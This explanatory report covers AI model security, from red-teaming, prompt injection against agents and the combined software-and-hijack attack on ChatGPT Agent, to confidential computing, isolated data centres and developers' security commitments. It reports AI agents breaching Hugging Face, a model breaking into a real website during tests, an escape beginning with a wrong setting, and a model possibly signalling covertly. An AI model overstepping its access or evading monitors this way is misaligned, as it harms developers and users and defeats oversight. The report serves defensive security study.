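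The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so training on thousands of examples fixed only a few weaknesses. The test was small, with 40 tasks on which the untrained model was known to be weak. But the larger collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four setups. A tester who reports thousands of successful attacks should therefore also say how many different techniques those attacks used.

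A repair can also stop the system from doing its job. In the same research, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own method in one test, but the agent it protected completed the user's task only 16 per cent of the time because the filter removed whole documents that the agent needed. A retest should therefore include normal tasks, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass a test that counts only successful attacks.

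David C warns against filters that search for known phrases, since attackers can always rephrase. Limits on what the system can do are more reliable. If an assistant has no permission to open the storage for model weights, no wording can change that, and a tester can check the setting in the conventional way. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker usually needs several tries to perfect an attack, so the failures may give an early warning.

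Bullwinkel and colleagues expect to raise the cost of attacks rather than eliminate them, ideally until an attack costs more than the attacker would gain. That standard is hard to meet for an assistant that can reach frontier model weights, because the weights are worth so much to a thief.

### Severity depends on what the model can reach

Testers can usually judge the severity of a conventional flaw by showing what access it gives. A single harmful answer from a model is harder to assess because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, testers may not know how often the same prompt would work, why it worked or what similar prompts would do. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

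The severity of a flaw in an AI agent depends mainly on the agent's permissions. Suppose hidden text in a software package causes a coding assistant to classify unsafe code as safe. A human reviewer may notice the mistake if the assistant only writes comments for review, but if it can approve changes to a training environment by itself, the same text could let an intruder alter a model. The tester therefore has to trace the consequences through the whole system before rating the flaw.

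Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when someone gets it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. Under the definition proposed by Allahbakhsh and colleagues, such an accident would not count as a penetration because no attacker is involved. Both views are reasonable, but they lead to different tests. An AI developer that wants to know whether intruders can steal its models should use the narrower definition and test separately for harm to ordinary users.

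### A test that needed both kinds of expertise

A 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites for its user, shows how software flaws and model flaws combine. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities in the product. At first they thought the product's other protections made these useless to an attacker.

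They then got round those protections by also hijacking the agent, so that it followed the attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

Two separate teams might have missed this, because software testers could have dismissed the vulnerabilities as impossible to exploit, and people testing only the model could have recorded a hijacked agent without seeing how much further an attacker could get. CAISI's team included experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

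OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report, but did not say exactly what it changed. An attack that needs several flaws fails if the developer repairs any one of them, so a quick software repair can stop a serious attack even if someone can still hijack the model in other ways. Testers should also report a software flaw that seems harmless on its own, because a later change in the model's behaviour could make it useful to an attacker.

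The position paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that organisations should treat AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cybersecurity red-teaming and add AI experts to existing teams. Some tests need other specialists too. Microsoft has relied on subject experts to judge answers about fields such as medicine and weapons, because its own testers and AI graders could not assess them reliably. Its team also tested one model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, since safety training in one language may not carry over fully to others.

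Biosecurity experts took part when the UK's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to ordinary changes in the product's settings, and others led to further training of the safeguards.

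A real attacker would have had none of this access. AISI could therefore find more flaws in the time available, but its success rate would be a poor estimate of what an outsider could achieve. Towards the end, finding an attack that worked against the whole system also set off many automatic warnings, which would probably have got a normal user banned. In its August 2026 account of outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI similarly says it does not consider the results typical of the public product, because testers sometimes lower safeguards to measure what a model can do.

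### A separate bounty for model behaviour

To allow for these differences, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The public can use the new programme to report problems that could cause real harm even if they are not conventional vulnerabilities, such as text written by an attacker that makes a user's agent leak private information.

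To qualify, such an attack must work at least 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI did not explain the threshold, but a high rate makes reports much easier to check. The threshold also excludes attacks that could be serious at scale, such as one that works 1 per cent of the time on a page that thousands of agents read.

An attack with a success rate close to the threshold may pass or fail by luck. If an attack works half the time and OpenAI tries it ten times, there is a 38 per cent chance that it will work fewer than five times. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which succeeded about 50 per cent of the time, would have been such a case.

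Jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope. OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular types of jailbreak, including ones that seek help with biological weapons, but it doesn't want public reports of a model using rude language or repeating information easily found online. This sensibly limits the number of reports, but it also means that the number of bounties paid would be a poor measure of how well a model follows its rules.

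### Are most failures still ordinary ones?

Some security specialists think the attention to model behaviour distracts from more common weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many discussions of AI security overlook ordinary flaws, such as outdated components and passwords left in code. They also describe a vulnerability in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that let outsiders reconstruct encrypted answers from the lengths of the tokens sent over the network. Extra training would not have fixed this vulnerability, because it lay in how the products sent data.

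Attackers also tend to use simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that seemed to have fooled an AI system for detecting fraud. The attackers had mostly used basic tricks, such as cropping or stretching a logo, rather than the mathematical attacks that most research papers study.

Several of the 2026 incidents support the same view. In Irregular's tests, a wrong setting gave OpenAI's models access to the internet, and the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site through what OpenAI called a basic vulnerability. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and Linwei Ding's theft at Google did not depend on manipulating a model either.

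These examples are a good reason to keep doing conventional tests, but they can't show what share of all failures is ordinary, because they are selected cases. Companies may also be better at recognising a stolen password than a model that quietly followed the wrong instruction. That share may also change as developers give agents more permissions, because each one makes a hijacked agent more useful to an attacker. I think it would be a mistake for most developers to pay for elaborate attacks on a model before checking that its storage and network settings are right.

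A related criticism is that "red-teaming" now covers too many activities for the term to be reassuring. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and research papers and found that what companies did under that name varied widely. They think red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without protecting them.

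Interviews with practitioners show the same confusion. In *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms hired to test AI systems described the work as imitating an adversary to find technical risks, while a risk management expert described it as testing in advance to avoid harmful output. Microsoft's team has used the term both for finding the outdated video component and for checking an image generator for gender bias. So if a developer says only that it has "red-teamed" a model, readers can't tell whether anyone tried to use the model to reach unreleased weights.

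### What a useful report should state

A tester can answer much of this criticism by describing exactly what happened. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the minimum evidence needed, including the assumed attacker, the objective at stake, the model's settings, the number of trials and the effect on the organisation. The following invented report concerns a coding assistant that reads outside software packages and proposes changes to an AI developer's training code.

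| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and safeguards | The exact model version, with all normal safeguards on |
| Attacker's starting point | Can publish a software package, but has no account at the company |
| Permissions | The assistant can propose changes but not approve them |
| Objective | Nobody outside the company can cause a change to training code |
| Trials | 20 scenarios with 30 attempts each |
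| Successes | 12 of 600 attempts, all in two scenarios, using three different techniques |
| Consequence | The assistant proposed a harmful change, which a person still had to approve |
| Detection | Monitoring flagged nine of the 12 successes |
| Repair and retest | New limits on the assistant, then no successes in 60 attempts at the two weak scenarios |
| Not tested | Other languages, and whether reviewers would notice the harmful change |

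The average success rate in this report is 2 per cent, but in the two weak scenarios it is 20 per cent. The retest is good evidence that the repair helped, because an attack with a 20 per cent success rate would almost certainly have worked at least once in 60 independent attempts. The remaining success rate in those scenarios could still be as high as about 5 per cent. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent, the company needs about 300 attempts without a success.

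The consequence in this case is limited only if the human reviewers do their job. The testers didn't check whether they do, so the report should not claim either that an attacker could have changed the training code or that one couldn't. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use "conditional penetration" for an attack that defeats an objective only under certain settings or permissions, and "behavioral susceptibility" for one that changes the AI's behaviour without defeating an objective. The invented finding should be classed as behavioral susceptibility until someone tests the reviewers.

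A report of no successful attacks needs the same details because, like a clean report on a network, it covers only what the testers tried. A developer can publish the numbers and conditions while keeping the text of the attacks private. Gray Swan similarly keeps its benchmarks private so that developers don't end up training models on them.

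## Why is advanced AI argued to need new infrastructure controls?

Penetration tests show a developer where its existing defences are weak. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) argues that repairing those defences would not be enough for advanced AI, and that chips, networks and data centres would have to change too. It proposes six measures to add to ordinary security, and says that achieving them at the scale of advanced AI would take research and investment.

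### Why not lock the weights away?

OpenAI's argument starts with a comparison to other valuable digital secrets. A root certificate key is the secret number at the top of the system that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. Its owner seldom needs it, so they can store it on an offline machine, divide it among several people and keep it under guard. Cryptocurrency owners can likewise store their keys in a "cold wallet" that has no network connection.

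Model weights are almost useless in offline storage. A computer needs them to answer customers' questions, and researchers have to load them onto a cluster to develop the next model. In both cases the computer must decrypt the weights before using them, and an intruder who controls that computer may be able to take a readable copy. OpenAI says this need for online availability distinguishes weights from other valuable software.

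However, some keys are also in constant use. Certificate companies use lesser keys to sign websites' certificates all day, and banks use keys to check card PINs. Both usually keep these keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that does the calculation and never reveals the key. OpenAI responds that devices which protect keys in use can perform only limited operations. Signing a certificate takes very little computation, while running a frontier model takes many of the fastest chips available. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold it, because each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A service that runs 100 copies would have decrypted weights on at least 1,300 chips.

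Some other assets challenge OpenAI's claim more strongly. A hospital's patient records and a trading firm's algorithms are valuable, always in use and impossible to recall once someone has copied them. Their owners rely mostly on ordinary access controls and monitoring, and thieves still regularly steal such data. This supports the view that weights need better protection, but it also suggests that weights are an extreme case of a familiar problem. Weights are easier to protect than patient records in one respect, because customers need only the model's answers, while doctors have to read the records themselves.

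RAND built on that difference in 2024, when it recommended developing something like a hardware security module for AI, which would run the model and release its answers but never its weights. If someone managed to build one at the necessary scale, the difference OpenAI described between weights and keys would largely disappear.

The most dangerous models may also come to need internet access less. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI automates AI research, the best models will be more valuable for use inside the company than for serving customers. A developer could then keep such a model off the internet and still profit from it.

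### How a chip earns the key to the weights

OpenAI's first measure is trusted computing for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Encryption has long protected files in storage and on their way across a network. Confidential computing extends the protection to the time when a chip is using them. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip. The key never leaves the chip, but anyone can check a signature made with it.
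2. When the chip starts, it records a digital fingerprint of the software and settings that control it.
3. The developer's key service sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprint and sends both back. This signed statement is the attestation, and the random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old one.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on the developer's approved list.
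5. If both checks succeed, the service releases the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the protected environment on that machine can open it.
6. The chip loads the encrypted weights and decrypts them only in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.

A thief who copies the storage gets an encrypted file without the key. An administrator who controls the host computer, which feeds data to the accelerator, should also see only encrypted data. OpenAI hoped to tie weights to particular chips, so that a stolen file would be useless on anyone else's hardware. Attestation also helps protect against tampering, because a machine running altered control software should fail the check.

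The scheme moves the risk elsewhere. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can get the key, so the developer still needs two-person approval and code review for that list. An approved program may also have a flaw that leaks the weights. Confidential computing does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

Thiergart and colleagues also describe how an attacker could combine several permitted operations to do something that no single one could do. They see two promising defences. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator's firmware verifies the sequence of tasks. The other is to allow only a small set of large programs that the developer has already checked, both individually and in combination. Developers could use the second without waiting for chip makers, but it may make their software more complicated to write.

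### Confidential computing on current chips

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for production use. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips now support it, and several teams have measured how much it slows the chips.

Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that confidential computing on the H100 chip reduced throughput, the amount of text the chip produces in a given time, by 4 to 8 per cent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger losses on the same type of chip when many requests arrived at once, and the larger of the two models tested reached its limit sooner. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reduced the loss on the newer B200 to between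 1 and 3 per cent, but only after configuring the software carefully.

A developer that wants to do the same amount of work needs more chips to make up the loss. In the last column, throughput is assumed to grow in proportion to the number of chips.

| Test | Throughput lost | Extra chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| B200, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | 1–3% | 1–3% |
| H100 (Chrapek and Copik) | 4–8% | 4–9% |
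| H100, many requests at once (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*) | 11.5–20.2% | 13–25% |
| B200, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 30–40% | 43–67% |

Much of the slowdown comes from moving data in and out of the chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on the H200 the slowdown is large for small jobs and shrinks as the chip does more calculation for each transfer. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted traffic between chips causes a further slowdown, which matters more for a model spread over many chips. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the slowdown is small, but they also published the much worse figures for standard software. None of these results comes from a frontier training run on thousands of chips, so the slowdown there is still unknown.

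The protection also has gaps. OpenAI warned in 2024 that confidential computing technologies on ordinary processors had had "their share of vulnerabilities" and that nobody should expect the accelerator versions to be flawless. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, still depends on the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor's protection could therefore expose the accelerator too. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to stop, which is a serious gap for a developer worried about states, because a state can bribe a technician or get an agent into the building.

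An attacker who extracts a chip's private key can do even more damage, because statements forged with it will look genuine. Pogorelec (2026) raises this problem in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* and notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on trusted hardware. The standard is the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, which sets conditions that hardware must meet before it receives the key to a model. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips, so it shows how the checks fit together but not how well they would resist an attack.

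It is also unclear how far frontier developers have adopted confidential computing. OpenAI's governance framework describes encryption in storage and in transit, which was possible long before confidential computing. In 2025 OpenAI also mentioned "cryptographic protections" when describing its security strategy, but the phrase may or may not cover weights in use.

### Cloud providers and their other customers

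A developer that rents computers shares a data centre, and sometimes a network, with the provider's other customers (tenants). OpenAI's second measure would prevent an intruder in one tenant's systems from reaching weights in another's. It would also keep the weights from the provider's engineers and technicians, and from anyone who bribed them or stole their passwords. Contracts and background checks can reduce the risk of a dishonest technician, but OpenAI also wanted strong technical controls.

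Cloud companies have started to sell such controls. In October 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, claimed in a press release that customers could hold their own encryption keys, decide when its staff may enter their systems and demand an attestation before releasing secrets. Protection during use across processors, accelerators and the links between them, which matters most for weights, was still a plan. CoreWeave intended to begin with some systems built on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, due in its cloud in the last quarter of the year. Until that protection works, a customer's own key protects the stored file, but the provider still runs the machine that decrypts it.

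Even with a complete version, the developer would still have to trust other companies. It would depend less on the cloud provider and more on the companies that make the chips and sign their firmware. This is an improvement if those companies are harder to infiltrate than a data centre with hundreds of staff and contractors, but a flaw in a widely used chip would affect every developer that relies on it.

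A developer can also keep some models out of some locations. In its plans for data centres in partner countries, OpenAI says that certain advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain locations, so it reviews deployments in advance. This is cruder than encryption, but it works against physical attacks that confidential computing does not cover.

### What does "air gap" mean?

People often recommend air gaps, and OpenAI agreed that separating networks is powerful, but it called "airgap" an underspecified term. A cluster still needs software updates and new data, and administrators have to reach it when something breaks. OpenAI therefore asked for AI systems that can work without the internet or any other untrusted network, with equally strict rules for the networks administrators use. It accepted that this would not suit some uses, such as tools that must connect to the internet.

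The term "air-gapped" needs explaining because later proposals for isolated systems still allow some connections. RAND's SL5 requires isolation except for weights that a working product needs. Thiergart and colleagues describe an "air-gapped" network that can include several data centres and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted long-distance links, though they are not sure that anyone can secure such links against a leading state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. A diode makes a connection easier to control, but a system that answers questions still needs a path for the answers to leave.

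Thiergart and colleagues' design puts the weights in smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside the isolated network, each in a single building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and data too large to send at that rate has to travel on an encrypted storage device.

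The limit is useful only if the model is much larger than the output that people legitimately need from it. Suppose an internal research system produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. With a limit just high enough for that output, a thief would need about 289 days to extract a one-terabyte model. A public chatbot that produces a million tokens a second needs a limit 100 times higher, which would cut the time to less than three days. Dividing the chatbot's work among many enclaves helps less than it seems to, because a thief could take a different part of the model from each.

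Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers could also reduce outgoing data by removing the model's reasoning and sending out only its answers. If nine tenths of the research system's tokens are reasoning, its limit on outgoing data could be ten times lower, and the theft would take nearly eight years. Hardware limits therefore suit a model used only for internal research much better than a popular product.

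They may also prevent developers from training one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange updates far larger than the limit. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging storage devices daily as a speculative solution, but current training methods would have to change a lot for that to work.

### Data centres that resist spies and drones

OpenAI's third measure concerns the data centre itself. It combines familiar precautions, such as fortification, constant monitoring and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, with research into newer ones. One is a remote "kill switch" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. Such a switch might stop a theft, but it would also give a saboteur a quick way to stop the developer's work. The developer would also need a backup to recover any wiped weights, and would have to guard that copy too.

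The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is much more specific because it adapts American rules for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence. It requires everyone to enter through a double-door vestibule and at least two fully vetted people to be present at all times. It forbids windows unless safety codes require them. Computers that process the most sensitive weights must be kept in shielded racks, because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals from which a skilled spy can extract information. The racks must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might use the signals to communicate secretly.

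Few commercial data centres have been built this way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such signals outside classified settings. The draft standard also lets the company's own security chief certify the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

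Data centres face physical attacks as well as spying. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). The law firm also warns that attackers may target cooling systems and building-management software. Shielding a rack does not protect it from an attack that shuts off the cooling.

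The supply of replacement parts is another weakness. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China will slow deliveries of generators, transformers and other components if the United States seems close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A developer can prepare for this possibility fairly cheaply by storing spare parts.

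### Standards, automated defence and layers

OpenAI's fourth measure is a set of audits designed for AI, so that developers can tell whether a data centre they rent is secure. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews with 21 experts, found that no standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Several were being developed by summer 2026. In July, the US standards institute, NIST, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses the threats and gives basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from CAISI.

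The Foundation for American Innovation advises writing such standards as additions to a proven general one. The SL5 draft does this by adding requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can see what is new, and an auditor doesn't have to start again.

The fifth measure, using AI for defence, is probably the furthest advanced. In 2024, OpenAI was already using its models to analyse security records that its human analysts could not have analysed themselves, and developers now rely on AI for much of their monitoring and testing. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods designed for ordinary corporate networks may not handle the amount of data that moves through an AI data centre. It adds that stopping a suspicious job is harder to justify when lost computing time is so expensive.

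Some of the evidence for AI defence is anecdotal. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour addressing them. A personal website is far easier to secure than a training cluster, and attackers can use similar tools. Defenders have an advantage, though, because they can give an AI system their source code and let it test repairs.

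The last measure is to combine several controls, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail, while researchers look for ways round all of them. If four independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets through. But layers are rarely independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw or dishonest administrator defeats all four, adding a fifth with the same weakness can't bring the risk below 1 per cent.

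Thiergart and colleagues apply this lesson to the links between buildings by requiring at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. It is much harder to apply to AI accelerators, because a developer can't easily pass the same work through chips from two manufacturers.

### The case for building early

Advocates of the most ambitious controls argue that ordinary security cannot stop a leading state, however well a company runs it. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods. From SL4 upwards, RAND therefore does not trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most. A state may know of many flaws that the developer doesn't. If software limits how fast data can leave a system, an intruder who takes over the software can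 remove the limit. A device that physically cannot send data any faster is much harder to defeat remotely.

Their second argument is that these controls take a long time to put in place. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop. If delivery took three years, for example, a developer that requested a suitable chip in 2028 would get it in 2031. Special buildings, reliable suppliers and a programme for vetting staff also take a long time to set up. RAND wanted investment to begin immediately for the same reason.

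Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025 and includes security staff from frontier AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore mainly covers work that developers have to start early. The draft does not settle whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

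RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but in August 2026 it wrote that developers could already build SL5 data centres for running finished models with proven technologies. The statements are compatible because the later one covers purpose-built facilities with a narrow job, which RAND recommends for national security and emergency response. The design strictly separates parts of the system and uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. Training is harder to protect this way because researchers keep changing the code. No company seems to have shown that the design works at the scale of a popular chatbot.

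Developers may need the government help that RAND expects at SL5 for tasks such as vetting staff. Private employers can investigate people only through sources legally open to them, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a top-priority state operation. The best encryption devices certified by the US National Security Agency are available only to the government and its contractors. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach SL5. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility instead of leaving it to business decisions.

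However, government methods may fit AI companies badly. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-leader of the Task Force, Thiergart (2025) said that American security clearances take too long for the industry and that many technical staff are not US citizens. She thought that the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Her objections carry extra weight because she wants companies to reach SL5. She concluded that the industry should adapt government methods where it could and otherwise invent new ones.

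### The case for finishing the ordinary work first

Sceptics can point out that developers have not finished the ordinary security work. In the same talk, given in May 2025, Thiergart's impression was that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were much further behind. Companies have strengthened their security since, but the incidents of 2026 still involved basic failures that shielded racks and attested chips would not have corrected. According to Help Net Security, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details leaked online, as well as previously unknown flaws. The escape that September began with a wrong setting.

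Hardware also does little to protect algorithmic secrets that people know, because a spy can get them by recruiting a researcher, without defeating an encrypted chip. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that stolen methods matter more than stolen weights. If so, the most expensive hardware protects the less important of the two.

Nobody has yet shown how much the strictest controls would hinder a working AI company. The slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured chip doesn't include the time researchers lose when each new program that uses the weights must be tested and signed before it can run. RAND's experts disagreed most about this kind of burden. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting more people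 use the weights through software that makes copying them difficult.

The sceptics' points are strong reasons to repair passwords and settings first, but weaker reasons to delay everything else. A developer can correct a wrong setting in a day, but it cannot add a missing security feature to a chip it has already bought. Ordering better chips and leaving room for shielding also takes little of security engineers' time away from ordinary repairs. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that good basic infrastructure and confidential computing are both important, so a developer can start on both without settling the larger dispute.

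The case for imposing the strictest daily rules now is much weaker. A ban on interactive coding would slow research immediately, and a developer could introduce it later if its buildings and chips were ready. How long the ban can wait depends on how soon a leading state might try to steal the weights, which outsiders can't know. Developers can at least measure how much productivity they would lose. Anthropic has already run jobs in prototype isolated environments to measure this loss, and publishing the results would give both sides a figure to discuss.

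## Who checks a developer's security, and what do the checks show?

Most of what the public knows about security at AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Their claims would be more reliable if they made written promises that outsiders could hold them to, if laws imposed penalties, or if outsiders inspected their defences. All three existed to some extent by December 2026, but none had given the public a tested answer to how hard it would be to steal a frontier model.

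### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's policy used to be a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. It relied on what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter protections if a model passed a certain level of capability, including protections against theft of the model's weights.

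Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the promise to do this regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now sets security goals in a roadmap, describes them as "not hard commitments" and says it will openly grade its own progress. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, which gives outsiders no commitment to enforce.

Self-grading works best for goals with a clear measure. One of Anthropic's goals was to be as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from bounties run between April and September, and marked the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Resistance to theft has no such measure, because nobody can count how many spies would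 have succeeded.

The new policy also added some outside scrutiny. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports and aims to have independent experts review them. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. However, the reports cover much more than theft. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misaligned AI is more than 60 pages long, and less than one of those pages covers the security of model weights.

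In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi recounts an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that it had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including a delay to Mythos. The list is evidence of good intentions, but it does not address the complaint about internal models, which are often the ones most worth stealing.

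OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties security to two levels of capability. At the High level, OpenAI requires controls including strictly limited access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock on-call staff and regular third-party audits. These controls apply to models with dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry or hacking, and to models that help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. For models that reach the High level only by helping researchers, the security controls are the only safeguard the framework requires, which suggests that OpenAI considers theft a central risk of such models.

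The list does not name the attackers that the controls should stop. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these", and that the framework lacks very ambitious measures and ways to hold the company to account. The criticism is fair, because a company could claim to limit access strictly whether 20 or 500 people had it.

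OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before it had a model at that level, but it had Astra before the update was ready. The company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

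OpenAI had paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new, stricter controls, and some training continued. It could argue that this was consistent with its promise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the August assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had defined stronger requirements by the time it made its final decision. But the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare these requirements with, so outsiders can't tell whether they were strong enough to end the halt.

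Everyone who decides such questions belongs to OpenAI. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he chooses decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Under the framework, the chief executive can also decide without the group.

All these promises depend on measuring a model's abilities correctly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model could also leave its weights too lightly guarded, even at a company that followed its framework exactly.

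Google DeepMind has been more specific. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends particular RAND security levels, so readers at least know what kind of attacker the company has in mind.

| Framework | Model's capability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic training in making chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
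| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automating the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and central records of AI development, with SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | A list of controls, with no named attacker |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a stronger standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | SL2 recommended |
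| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Greatly speeding up AI research, or fully automating it | SL3 or SL4 recommended |

OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Weakening protection against theft makes sense if the rival has published its weights, because a thief then has little reason to steal OpenAI's. It makes much less sense if the rival has guarded its weights badly but not published them, since most attackers still wouldn't have the rival's weights.

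### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can show that they comply. Developers that sign the code must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because stealing it would add little danger.

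The developer still sets its own security goal. It could decide that it does not need to stop attacks by a leading state, and the Commission would then have to argue that this goal was inadequate. The code also requires signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, within days.

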